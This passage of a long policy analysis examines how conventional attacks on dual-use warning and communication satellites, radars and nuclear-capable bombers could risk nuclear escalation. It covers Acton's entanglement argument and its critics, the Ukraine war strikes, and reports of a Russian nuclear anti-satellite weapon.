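This step seems to assume that the United States could limit the damage. In a preface added after publication, Acton denies that it could. He has long held that the United States cannot deprive Russia or China of its second-strike capability. He argues that the United States openly plans for damage-limitation operations, and that political leaders may not realise how badly these would work. They could therefore feel pressure to use an option of little value.

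In the Belfer Center brief, Acton considers the loss of a satellite more likely to lead to nuclear threats than to nuclear use. If nuclear weapons were used, he thinks a limited strike meant to frighten the opponent would be more likely than an attempt to disarm it. The United States might also bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia, which would widen a war that both sides had tried to keep small. China or Russia might disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, and Washington might take this as preparation for an attack.

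### How much an attack on a satellite reveals

Whether officials should see a blinded satellite as a sign of nuclear attack depends on how many other reasons the enemy has to blind it. Say that during a war Washington puts the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 5 percent, and that an enemy planning one would attack the warning satellites first 80 percent of the time. (These figures are again invented.) If an enemy with no nuclear plans would attack them only 10 percent of the time, then after an attack the chance of a nuclear strike is

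(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

If the satellites also guide missile defences in the conventional war, an enemy with no nuclear plans has much more reason to attack them. If the chance that such an enemy attacks rises from 10 percent to 60 percent, the estimated chance that an attacker has nuclear plans is only about 7 percent. But the overall chance of an attack rises from 13.5 percent to 61 percent.

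Entanglement thus makes attacks on warning satellites more frequent and each attack less informative. The danger in misinterpreted warning is that officials reason from the first set of figures when the second applies. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, therefore emphasizes making officials aware of the conventional motives for such attacks. Awareness would help less with the other two mechanisms, which depend on both the attacker's motive and what the victim has lost.

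The figures also show a drawback of reserving some satellites for nuclear use, an option Acton mentions but does not endorse. An enemy would have little conventional reason to attack these satellites, but an attack on them would be very alarming.

Officials may not know whether a satellite has been attacked. Raju and Wan note that satellites often develop faults, and that operators used to blame natural causes such as radiation. Now that many states can interfere with satellites, an operator may suspect an enemy instead. A victim who discovers a cyber intruder in a warning system may also be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to disable it.

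### Russian and Chinese dependence

All three countries use satellites for warning, communications, intelligence and navigation, but some depend on them more than others. Official documents say more about what governments want to deter than about how their forces would manage without satellites.

The United States has threatened nuclear retaliation most openly. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the country might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command or warning systems. The 2022 version refers more vaguely to a narrow range of "high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

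Russia's stated policy is similar. Raju and Wan point to its 2014 military doctrine, which lists disruption of missile warning and space monitoring among the threats its forces must be ready to meet. A 2020 policy document allowed for nuclear use after an attack on critical sites whose loss would undermine a nuclear response, a category that could include satellites. Russia replaced that document in November 2024. In a later SIPRI study, *The Space–Nuclear Nexus in European Security* (2025), Raju and Grego report that the new version lists anti-satellite weapons among the things Russia aims to deter.

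Losing its satellites would not necessarily leave Russia without warning of a nuclear attack. Podvig's history found that Soviet planners gave satellite warning a limited role, and Russia still has ground radars. But those radars also have both nuclear and conventional uses, because they can track US satellites as well as missiles and could help Russia attack those satellites. The United States would then have a conventional military reason to destroy part of Russia's nuclear warning system.

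China says the least about its satellites. Its policy of never using nuclear weapons first would rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack in space, if the policy held in wartime. In 2019 Russia announced that it would help China build a missile warning system, but Raju and Grego find no evidence that the two countries plan to join their systems. Sharing data would improve both countries' missile warning, but it would also tie their decisions together and might draw one into the other's war.

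Better missile warning could make China more vulnerable to crisis instability. A country that plans to launch before enemy warheads land needs its warning satellites, while one that plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate can lose them without losing its nuclear options. The US Defense Department expects China to adopt launch on warning for some missiles within the decade, though Raju and Grego see no unambiguous sign that its doctrine has changed. Acton argues that after such a change, US attacks on Chinese warning systems could make Beijing fear that it must use its missiles or lose them. By contrast, French and British nuclear strategies rely on submarines that would survive an attack and, according to Raju and Grego, do not require missile warning.

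Raju and Grego think China is more cautious in space than Russia. China launches far more satellites and increasingly depends on them for civilian and military purposes, so it has more to lose. In 2024, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution against weapons of mass destruction in space, while China abstained. US reports of a Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon had prompted the resolution.

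### Commercial satellites in nuclear communications

Shabbir (2026) writes in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, an opinion article in SpaceNews, that states in the 1960s built their nuclear command, control and communications systems to be secret, national and insulated from outside influence. According to Robitzski's (2026) summary of the article, nuclear command in space now relies increasingly on commercial satellites as well as government ones, which blurs the lines between civilian, commercial and military infrastructure.

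The risk depends on what the companies do. Private contractors have long built satellites that the government owns and operates, which does not create new targets. But if the government leased capacity on a commercial network for nuclear messages, or put its own equipment on a company's satellite, an enemy attacking that network for conventional reasons might cut a nuclear link without knowing it was there. The extra route would also make nuclear communications harder to cut completely. Which effect matters more depends on whether the commercial link is a backup for government links or a replacement for them.

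There is little public evidence that nuclear orders travel over commercial networks. Space Systems Command's *Forging the Future* (2026) describes a four-day event in March 2026 at which the US Space Force discussed strategic satellite communications with companies. The director of a nuclear command and control office took part. This shows official interest in industry's help, but not which communications each satellite will carry.

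The best-documented commercial case is the use of Starlink in Ukraine, a conventional war. Raju and Wan report that SpaceX and the US government had been negotiating for weeks before a public Twitter exchange in February 2022 made it look as if Elon Musk had decided on the spot to supply Ukraine with terminals. SpaceX later said it had limited Ukraine's use of the network for attack drones. An opponent trying to judge US intentions would have struggled to tell the company's decisions from the government's, which matters more if the same company also carries nuclear communications. Russia has warned at the UN that "quasi-civilian" satellites may become legitimate targets. Both Russia and China object to commercial involvement in military operations, though the United States accuses Chinese companies of selling images to Russian forces.

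### The American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a conference that the United States had put "space control weapons" into orbit and could use them to protect its forces. SpacePolicyOnline's *Meink* (2026) reported that he refused to elaborate on stage, saying only that he had chosen the phrase carefully. Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) reported that he did not disclose whether the weapons physically destroy their targets.

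Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which tracks anti-satellite weapons, suggested that he might mean jammers. She assumes that the United States has jammers in space, as Russia and China do. Even so, she said his statement was the first time any government official had acknowledged a purpose-built weapon in space, rather than a satellite that could be used as one. She fears that Russia and China will use the statement to justify their own programmes, and that the United States would lose most from a conflict in space because it depends most on satellites.

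The kind of weapon matters a great deal for entanglement. A jammer could interrupt a warning satellite's radio reports to the ground until its operator turned it off, but it would not damage the infrared telescope. A weapon that destroyed the satellite would leave a permanent gap in coverage. A weapon already near its target could act with much less notice than a missile from the ground, which needs hours to reach geostationary orbit. Since Meink did not say which kind he meant, Russian and Chinese planners have reason to prepare for the worst one. ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026) describes his statement as a clear warning to both countries. A deliberately vague warning may deter attacks on US forces, but it also gives China and Russia new reason to worry about their own warning satellites.

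The statement is evidence that a weapon exists, or at least that the US government wants others to believe it does. It does not establish that the weapon threatens nuclear-related satellites, and Meink did not mention AI.

### Software that moves satellites and judges intent

AI could steer a satellite without human commands or assess whether an approaching satellite is hostile. Ordinary automation already commonly handles some steering. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, for example, manoeuvre automatically when the estimated risk of a collision passes a set threshold. Raju and Wan list collision avoidance, checks on a satellite's condition and the processing of intelligence data as uses of AI in space, but say it is difficult to estimate how far China, Russia and the United States have adopted it. They do not identify any nuclear warning or command satellite that uses it.

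Hostile intent is harder to judge, because an approaching satellite's path can look much the same whether it is inspecting, listening, drifting out of control or preparing to attack. Chinese, Russian and US satellites have approached one another in geostationary orbit without agreement, and no rule sets a minimum distance.

A machine-learning program would face the same problem as in missile warning. It would have many harmless approaches to learn from but no real physical attacks. If it assessed 1,000 approaches a year and wrongly labeled 1 percent of the harmless ones as hostile, it would produce about ten false warnings a year and quite possibly no correct ones.

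Responding to an approaching satellite is often less urgent than responding to a missile warning. Satellites in neighbouring geostationary orbits usually move slowly relative to one another. At 10 metres per second, an intruder 100 kilometres away needs almost three hours to arrive, long enough for people to study its path and telephone its owner. At 1 kilometre per second it needs 100 seconds, and only an automatic response would be in time. The case for automation is therefore stronger for fast interceptors than for the slow approaches that have actually occurred.

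A warning satellite that automatically turned or moved to avoid a supposed attacker might temporarily stop watching a missile field, so a false alarm about the approaching satellite could create a gap in warning. If the approaching satellite also reacted automatically, each might classify the other's manoeuvre as further evidence of hostility. No published incident shows this happening with a nuclear-related satellite.

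Development is moving towards software that judges whether a nearby satellite is hostile. Raju and Grego report that the European Defence Fund has invested in studies of "bodyguard" satellites that would monitor their surroundings autonomously. According to a news digest from The Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre, the Space Force has opened its secretive tracking of foreign satellites to commercial firms. Neither source shows that software now makes this judgement about satellites near nuclear-related ones, or that it can act on the result.

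Raju and Wan worry that AI will leave leaders less time to decide, because faster analysis creates pressure to respond faster. But if software identifies an intruder an hour sooner and the intruder still arrives at the same time, leaders gain an hour. They lose time only if the opponent also speeds up its attacks, or if officials treat the quick answer as a reason to act at once. Acton's argument does not rely on machine learning, so the danger he describes would remain even if every satellite used fixed rules.

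### Backups and dispersed constellations

If the United States lost the use of its infrared satellites, it would still have its ground radars and submarines. Its leaders could also wait to see whether the radars detected anything, whereas a president has minutes to decide after a missile alarm.

Missile-warning radars may be fairly safe from incidental attack. In 2019 Acton judged that only one US warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles, so an opponent would have little reason to strike the others in a conventional war. He expected this protection to weaken as states built conventional missiles with longer ranges. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for most warning radars to detect. If the United States deployed conventional gliders,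 Russian and possibly Chinese warning satellites would take on the conventional role of detecting them, which would give the United States a reason to attack those satellites.

Another answer is to use more satellites. According to The Aerospace Corporation, the Space Force's design for a constellation of ten missile-warning satellites in medium orbit has passed its preliminary design review. Hays and Mineiro quote General Chance Saltzman, who as head of the Space Force asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. With that many satellites, the enemy would gain little from destroying one, and the loss would not suggest an attempt to cut off the president.

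Dispersal gives less protection against a cyberattack on shared software or a strike on a ground station, either of which could disable many satellites at once. Large networks would also be useful in conventional war, so an enemy would probably attack some of their satellites early. Nuclear command would then suffer more frequent damage, though each loss would be smaller and less alarming. This trade-off seems worthwhile as long as the network keeps working with many satellites missing and its designers do not neglect the nuclear mission, a risk that Hays and Mineiro raise.

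### Would leaders really escalate?

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) reject the entanglement argument altogether. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma. A government that fears for its nuclear forces can negotiate, surrender, retaliate conventionally, send submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. Starting a nuclear war against an opponent with a secure second strike is almost always worse than any of these, because it invites the attack the government fears. They also find the argument inconsistent, because if second-strike forces reliably deter nuclear attack, they should deter a frightened government too.

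Kroenig and Massa's main example is China, which keeps its warheads under tight central control and had no robust early-warning system when they wrote. Its leaders could move missiles into tunnels rather than fire them. Kroenig and Massa add that dual-use systems may even be stabilising, because they give an attacker more targets to destroy before it can disarm its opponent.

Kroenig and Massa make a strong case against the idea that losing a satellite would drive a rational government to launch everything it has, but their case is weaker against Acton's actual claim. Acton expects threats, dispersal of missiles and wider conventional strikes more often than nuclear use, and these include several of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa recommend. Moving missiles or sending submarines out of port may seem safe to the government that orders it but look like preparation for war to its opponent.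 Kroenig and Massa accept that such measures could raise the risk of a nuclear accident and say this may deserve further study.

Two of Acton's mechanisms also concern the United States, which has a secure second strike. Kroenig and Massa doubt that any responsible US president would use nuclear weapons first merely because an enemy's intentions were ambiguous. Acton's preface on damage limitation, written before their paper and in response to other readers, offers a partial answer, which is that leaders may overestimate what an early strike could achieve. He also notes that the United States has officially threatened to consider nuclear use in these circumstances. But he thinks the threat is disproportionate and likely to look like bluster, which gives the sceptics some support.

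Kroenig and Massa's historical evidence comes from the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan. In these cases states used or threatened to use dual-capable systems for decades, and no leader chose nuclear escalation. This record is reassuring about aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, but it is weaker evidence about satellites, because no nuclear power has lost a warning satellite to an enemy in wartime. Some of their other points also do not apply to satellites. They calculate, for instance, that a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and first detected 100 kilometres away leaves about six minutes to react, too little time to order a nuclear strike before its bombs fall. A government that has lost a satellite may have days to react, which makes a hasty launch less likely but leaves more time for threats and countermoves.

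The remaining disagreement is about how leaders would behave in a situation that has never occurred. One can reasonably expect attacks on dual-use satellites to make a conventional war more dangerous and still think direct nuclear retaliation for such an attack is unlikely. Raju and Wan acknowledge that fear of escalation might keep states from attacking warning satellites. They doubt that states can rely on this fear, because governments keep their red lines vague and an attacker may care more about the conventional advantage.

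### Keep-out zones and other proposals

A keep-out zone would set a minimum distance between one country's satellites and another's most important ones. Raju and Wan discuss a proposal for such zones around nuclear command and warning satellites in geostationary and highly elliptical orbits. A zone would give the owner time to respond to an intruder, though it would not physically stop one. It would also make an approach easier to interpret, since an operator with no hostile purpose would have no reason to send a satellite in unannounced. At the closing speed of 10 metres per second used above, each extra 36 kilometres would give the owner another hour.

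Critics object that a zone resembles a claim to own part of space, which international law forbids. Zones would also not protect satellites from ground-launched missiles, lasers, jamming or cyberattacks. Raju and Wan consider it easier to justify a promise not to make close approaches without coordination, along with procedures for exchanging information when a close approach happens and hotlines for incidents in space.

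They also propose an agreement not to attack or disrupt nuclear command systems, and admit that it would be difficult to verify. Including dual-use satellites would protect equipment that helps one side win a conventional war, so the other side would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. But excluding them would leave the satellites that cause the problem unprotected.

Acton proposes banning anti-satellite tests above a certain altitude, which would help protect the warning and communications satellites in high orbits. This ban would go further in one respect than the 2022 US pledge, which covers only destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth. He also suggests a norm against cyber interference with command systems, but expects both measures to be very hard to define and carry out.

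Acton gave priority to steps that each country could take alone, since agreements looked unlikely when he wrote. In the United States, he would make a senior Pentagon official, probably the under secretary for policy, responsible for checking war plans and new equipment for the risk of inadvertent escalation. This is a modest remedy, but it would give that official the job of asking what else a satellite does before the United States attacks it.

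## Attacks on nuclear-related systems in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a partial test of how leaders react when conventional attacks damage their nuclear forces or warning systems. Since 2023 Ukraine has repeatedly struck Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and in 2024 it damaged a radar that warns Russia of nuclear attack. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in the war. Commercial satellite networks have also become targets and a source of disputes.

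### Viasat and Starlink

Viasat is a US company that provides broadband in Europe through its KA-SAT satellite. Wan dates the cyberattack on the KA-SAT network to 22 February 2022, but Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) gives 24 February, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion. At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. The attacker also entered the network's management system through a badly configured remote-access device, and from there sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. From about 04:15, tens of thousands of modems across much of Europe went offline, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine.

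The satellite was unharmed. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident* reports that the malware resembled earlier code that experts widely attribute to Sandworm, a Russian hacking group. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Reuters report of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war.

Russia was the suspected attacker, so the episode provides evidence of how its opponents react to an attack, but they had little reason to see a nuclear threat. Viasat says that the government users it managed directly kept their service, and its account contains no indication that any country lost a link used by its nuclear forces. The attack illustrates the risk of sending nuclear messages over commercial networks, because an operation probably aimed at Ukraine's armed forces also cut off households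 in western Europe.

Raju and Grego note that Ukraine used SpaceX's Starlink network after its own communications infrastructure was destroyed. The best-known dispute is over September 2022, when Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with drone boats that relied on Starlink. The boats lost their connection and the attack failed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later said he had refused an emergency request to extend coverage there because it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage cut, then accepted that it had never been on in that area. Isaacson also reported that Musk feared a Russian nuclear response.

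If that report is right, the head of a company acted on fear of nuclear escalation and helped to stop a conventional attack. Russia's response to Starlink has included its UN warning about "quasi-civilian" satellites. Raju and Grego also report a rise in cyber and electronic attacks on space systems during the war.

### The strikes on Russian warning radars

Ukraine attacked two sites in Russia's early-warning system in May 2024. The first was a drone attack on 22 May at Armavir, east of Crimea, according to Liang (2024) in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*. Satellite images later confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars there. The second attack, on 26 May, targeted a radar near Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around the radar but no visible damage to it. The images' resolution was too low to show how much damage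 the drone had done, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2024).

In *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024), a Ukrainian official confirmed that Ukrainian military intelligence had carried out the strikes and said Russia used the radars to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. A US official disagreed, saying the sites had played no part in the war. Washington told Kyiv it was concerned because Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

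In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) mostly agrees with the US official. The Armavir radar could probably detect some of Ukraine's US-supplied ballistic missiles, but it covered only a small part of the war zone, and those missiles seemed to be getting through anyway. It is therefore a weak example of entanglement. The Orsk radar is hardly an example, because it was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine.

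Acton thought the strikes had probably done little harm to the warning system, which has some redundancy. He worried more that Russia, if it feared further strikes and lost confidence in its warning system, might be more likely to launch on a false alarm. Russia might also suspect, wrongly in Acton's view, that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. He thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons but might make threats or put its nuclear forces on higher alert to discourage more attacks.

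On 3 June Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent the strikes. Acton nevertheless wrote three days later that Moscow had been silent. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, had already speculated on Telegram that Washington might have known of the attacks or directed them. None of these accounts reports a change in the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces.

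### Operation Spider Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins, which Russian drivers delivered without knowing what was inside. The roofs then opened by remote control, with the drones only a short flight from their targets, the bases at Dyagilevo, Ivanovo, Olenya in the Arctic, and Belaya in Siberia, which is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

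Russia had been using bombers from these bases to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, but many of these aircraft can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine first claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials said about 20 were hit, of which 10 or 11 were destroyed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 affected in drone footage. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, lists the likely losses as seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo aircraft. Wan's figure of 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers disabled is close to the other counts, although it comes from the Russian website Pravda.ru.

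The attack appears to have weakened Russian nuclear forces less than Wan suggests in concluding that it "effectively undermined" them. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* estimates that Russia had about 65 bombers with a strategic nuclear role, 52 Tu-95s and 13 Tu-160s, so the loss of seven was about 11 percent. Bombers carry 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. If those 586 warheads were spread evenly across the bombers, the attack removed the means of delivering about 63 of them, or 2 percent of all Russian strategic warheads. The attack did not damage Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, so Russia could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

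#### What guided the drones

CSIS's two analyses differ on how far AI guided the drones. The one on Russia's bombers says the drones found and struck their targets on their own, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. The other says operators flew them remotely through Russian mobile phone networks, with AI probably helping to aim them. It found no public confirmation that any drone struck autonomously. Ukrainian planners had studied old Soviet bombers in museums to find weak points such as fuel tanks and missile mounts, and may have used images of them to train recognition software.

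The SBU, quoted by the defence publisher Janes, said that some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off automatically on reaching the target. This may not have involved machine learning. The drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that keeps an aircraft stable and can fly it to set points on a map using fixed rules. Following a stored route does not require machine learning, though recognising a bomber in a camera image would. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found more generally that machine learning let drones perform tasks they had been trained for, but not adapt to the battlefield without human help.

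AI may have made the strikes more accurate, but the operation depended much more on 18 months of planning and on getting the trucks close to the bases. Skilled pilots with a good connection could probably have done most of the damage without AI.

#### How Russia responded

Official Russian statements were restrained. The Defence Ministry acknowledged that several aircraft had caught fire and claimed to have repelled attacks at other bases. Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to help stop further escalation, while the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson accused the West of supporting the attack. President Vladimir Putin told President Donald Trump that he would respond. Russia showed no public sign of changing its nuclear posture.

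Wan reports that some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and that some military bloggers demanded one, but found no similar clamour among officials. The bloggers' anger is poor evidence of what the Kremlin considered. Officials have made nuclear threats on other occasions. In November 2024, after Western governments let Ukraine fire their missiles deep into Russia, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, claimed that Russia had a right to retaliate against Kyiv and NATO with weapons of mass destruction.

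### Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine

Putin approved a new version of Russia's published nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, between the radar strikes and Spider Web. Like the 2020 version, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024) allows nuclear use after an attack on critical sites "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". This wording plainly covers warning radars and arguably covers bombers.

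The clause was therefore already in force when Ukraine hit the Armavir radar. Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly* compares the two versions and finds the main changes elsewhere:

| Subject | 2020 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack on Russia | Nuclear use possible if the state's very existence is in jeopardy | Nuclear use possible if the attack critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity |
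| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | No such provision | Counts as a joint attack by both |
| Massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones | No such provision | Nuclear use possible on reliable data that they are crossing Russia's border |

CSIS says that Spider Web met the doctrine's conditions for a nuclear response. That is debatable, because losing a tenth of its strategic bombers would not have stopped Russia from retaliating. The new provision on massive air attacks fits even less well, since the drones took off inside Russia and did not cross the border. The joint-attack provision would apply only if Moscow decided that a nuclear power had taken part or given support. The doctrine's conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it. The doctrine also names uncertainty about when and how Russia might use nuclear weapons as a principle of deterrence.

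Russia Matters collected experts' reactions to Russia's revised nuclear doctrine. William Alberque, a former arms control director at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, called the text a propaganda tool, not actual doctrine. Matthew Bunn of Harvard thought the short-term chance of nuclear use had not risen. The Polish analysis *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from PISM, describes the revision as an attempt to intimidate NATO. The retired Russian general Yevgeny Buzhinsky said it had significantly lowered the threshold for nuclear use, but expected the West not to believe it.

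The doctrine may also be a poor guide to when the danger of nuclear use is greatest. According to Russia Matters, Putin reportedly considered using nuclear weapons in the second half of 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and US intelligence put the chance at 50 percent. Russia's published doctrine at the time did not provide for nuclear use in that situation. The danger rose because Russia faced possible defeat on the battlefield, not because of an attack on a radar, bomber or satellite.

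### More strikes on bombers in 2026

Ukraine has continued to attack Russia's bomber fleet. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, citing The Telegraph, describes drone strikes on the Engels air base on 19 July and 28 August 2026. One Tu-95 lost its tail and another had a badly damaged wing. Analysts doubted that either would fly again, and Russia has built no new Tu-95s since 1992. In November, Ukraine said it had hit three MiG-31s and two other aircraft at Savasleyka, a base for jets that launch Kinzhal missiles. Cole reported in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* that Moscow had not commented.

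Russia has responded by moving the bombers away. Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base*, a Ukrainian report that relies on the monitoring group AviVector, says that almost the entire strategic bomber fleet was probably at one base in the Far East in early November. The aircraft can still attack Ukraine, and a Ukrainian air force spokesman said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* that they could return to European Russia within half a day.

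The move protects the bombers from Ukrainian drones but weakens nuclear stability. With 47 bombers parked in the open at a single base, one nuclear warhead could destroy most of the fleet. Russia has apparently accepted this risk, which suggests that it worries more about Ukrainian drones than about a surprise nuclear attack. It can also tolerate the risk because most of its warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles.

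### Which episodes involved satellites and AI

| Episode | Link to nuclear forces | Role of satellites | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | None known | Attack on a satellite network's modems | None known |
| Starlink, 2022 | Reported fear of a nuclear response | Ukraine needed the network for its attack | None known |
| Radar strikes, 2024 | Direct: nuclear warning | Images showed the damage afterwards | None known |
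| Spider Web, 2025 | Direct: nuclear-capable bombers | Possibly helped planners | Probably helped with aiming |

Spider Web comes closest to combining nuclear weapons, AI and space, but satellites do not seem to have made much difference. The drones' control signals travelled over mobile phone networks on the ground. A photograph showed the head of the SBU looking at what seemed to be current satellite images of the bases, but Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* says this does not confirm that Ukraine had current images, because its intelligence service may have reused old ones. Current images would have helped planners choose targets, but the targets were large aircraft parked in the open at known bases. None of the four episodes involved both satellites and AI in a way that affected the nuclear danger.

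### How much the absence of nuclear use proves

The war counts against any simple prediction that attacks on nuclear-related systems lead to nuclear use. CSIS mentions strikes that destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers in July and August 2023. Together with the two radar strikes, Spider Web and the two strikes on Engels, these make at least seven attacks. If each had carried a one in two risk of nuclear use, the chance that none of the seven would lead to it would have been less than 1 percent. With a risk of one in ten per attack, that chance would have been 48 percent, and with a risk of one in 100, it would have been 93 percent.

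The record therefore rules out a very high risk but provides little evidence about a small one. Acton argued after the radar strikes that even a slight increase in the likelihood of nuclear war is undesirable because the consequences would be so severe. The seven attacks also provide less evidence than seven independent cases would, because the same Russian leaders made the decisions each time, in the same war.

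Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons further limits the lesson. In the earlier model, an attack on a warning system is dangerous partly because it raises *p*, the estimated chance that a nuclear strike will follow. Ukraine could not follow its drones with a nuclear strike, so *p* would rise only if Moscow believed that the United States was behind the attack. In a war between the United States and Russia, the attacker would have nuclear weapons.

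Russia's behaviour fits this explanation. CSIS finds that Russia has usually reacted mildly when Ukraine used its own drones, even against nuclear-capable bombers, and more forcefully when it saw Western involvement. After Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia in November 2024, Russia fired a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. Russia seems to have cared more about who was behind an attack than about whether the target had a nuclear role. There are too few cases to be sure, and Russia had other reasons to respond to the Western missiles, such as discouraging their use.

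The war gives some support to both sides of the entanglement debate. Kroenig and Massa argued that a government worried about its nuclear forces would hide or move them before it used them, and Russia moved its bombers. Acton expected threats more often than nuclear use, and Ryabkov made a threat after the radar strikes. But the damage was small. Over several years, Russia lost the use of one or perhaps two warning radars and a minority of its bombers. Losing several radars and satellites in one night would be a harder test, and American restraint may have helped prevent anything like it. If Ukraine spared other radars because Washington objected, the calm outcome is weaker evidence of how much damage Russia would tolerate.

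## Russia's reported nuclear weapon against satellites

Ukraine has attacked nuclear forces with conventional weapons, while the United States says that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, most of which have no nuclear role. The matter became public on 14 February 2024, when Mike Turner, then chair of the House Intelligence Committee, pressed the Biden administration to declassify information about a "serious national security threat". *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that White House spokesperson John Kirby called Russia's pursuit of the weapon "troubling" and that unnamed officials described the weapon as nuclear-capable.

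### Cosmos 2553 and Sputnik-S

US officials connect the programme with Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine. Russia said the satellite was testing equipment under radiation and heavy charged particles, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026). It orbits at about 2,000 kilometres, where natural radiation is strong and there are few other satellites. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) argues that a warhead waiting in orbit would need electronics that survive long exposure, so this orbit fits Russia's explanation but would also suit a rehearsal for a weapon.

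Olivia Salembier, writing in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), thinks Cosmos 2553 is probably a mock-up of the weapon. Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* quotes Pavel Podvig, who wrote the history of Russia's warning satellites, as saying US officials eventually acknowledged that nothing on board was nuclear. In April 2025 the satellite appeared to be spinning uncontrollably, and Reuters reported that it may have failed late in 2024.

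The US Defense Intelligence Agency has stood by its assessment. Its 2025 threat report described a Russian satellite that could carry a nuclear device, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia’s counterspace developments*. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) covers a newer report, in which the agency warns of the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites".

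On 23 November 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Russia had assembled a satellite called Sputnik-S, with a nuclear warhead, several years ago and was keeping it near Moscow. Western intelligence services had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, a period that ends in early January 2027. The German government said it took the reports very seriously but warned against "excessive nervousness", according to *Medienberichte*, a dpa news agency report.

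The German claim is much stronger than the American one, because a satellite that can carry a nuclear device may not be carrying one. The German claim rests on anonymous sources, and Germany's foreign intelligence service and Space Command would neither confirm nor deny it. Podvig says that Sputnik-S is not new and that earlier reports described it as the delayed second satellite in a pair with Cosmos 2553. He calls the evidence that Russia is planning anything nuclear "extremely thin".

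Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia had no plans to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Rusland afviser planer om atombevæbnet satellit i rummet* (2026). The Russian embassy in Berlin called the accusations part of a propaganda campaign. Peskov's denial could be true even if Russia has built the weapon and is holding it in reserve.

### What Starfish Prime did

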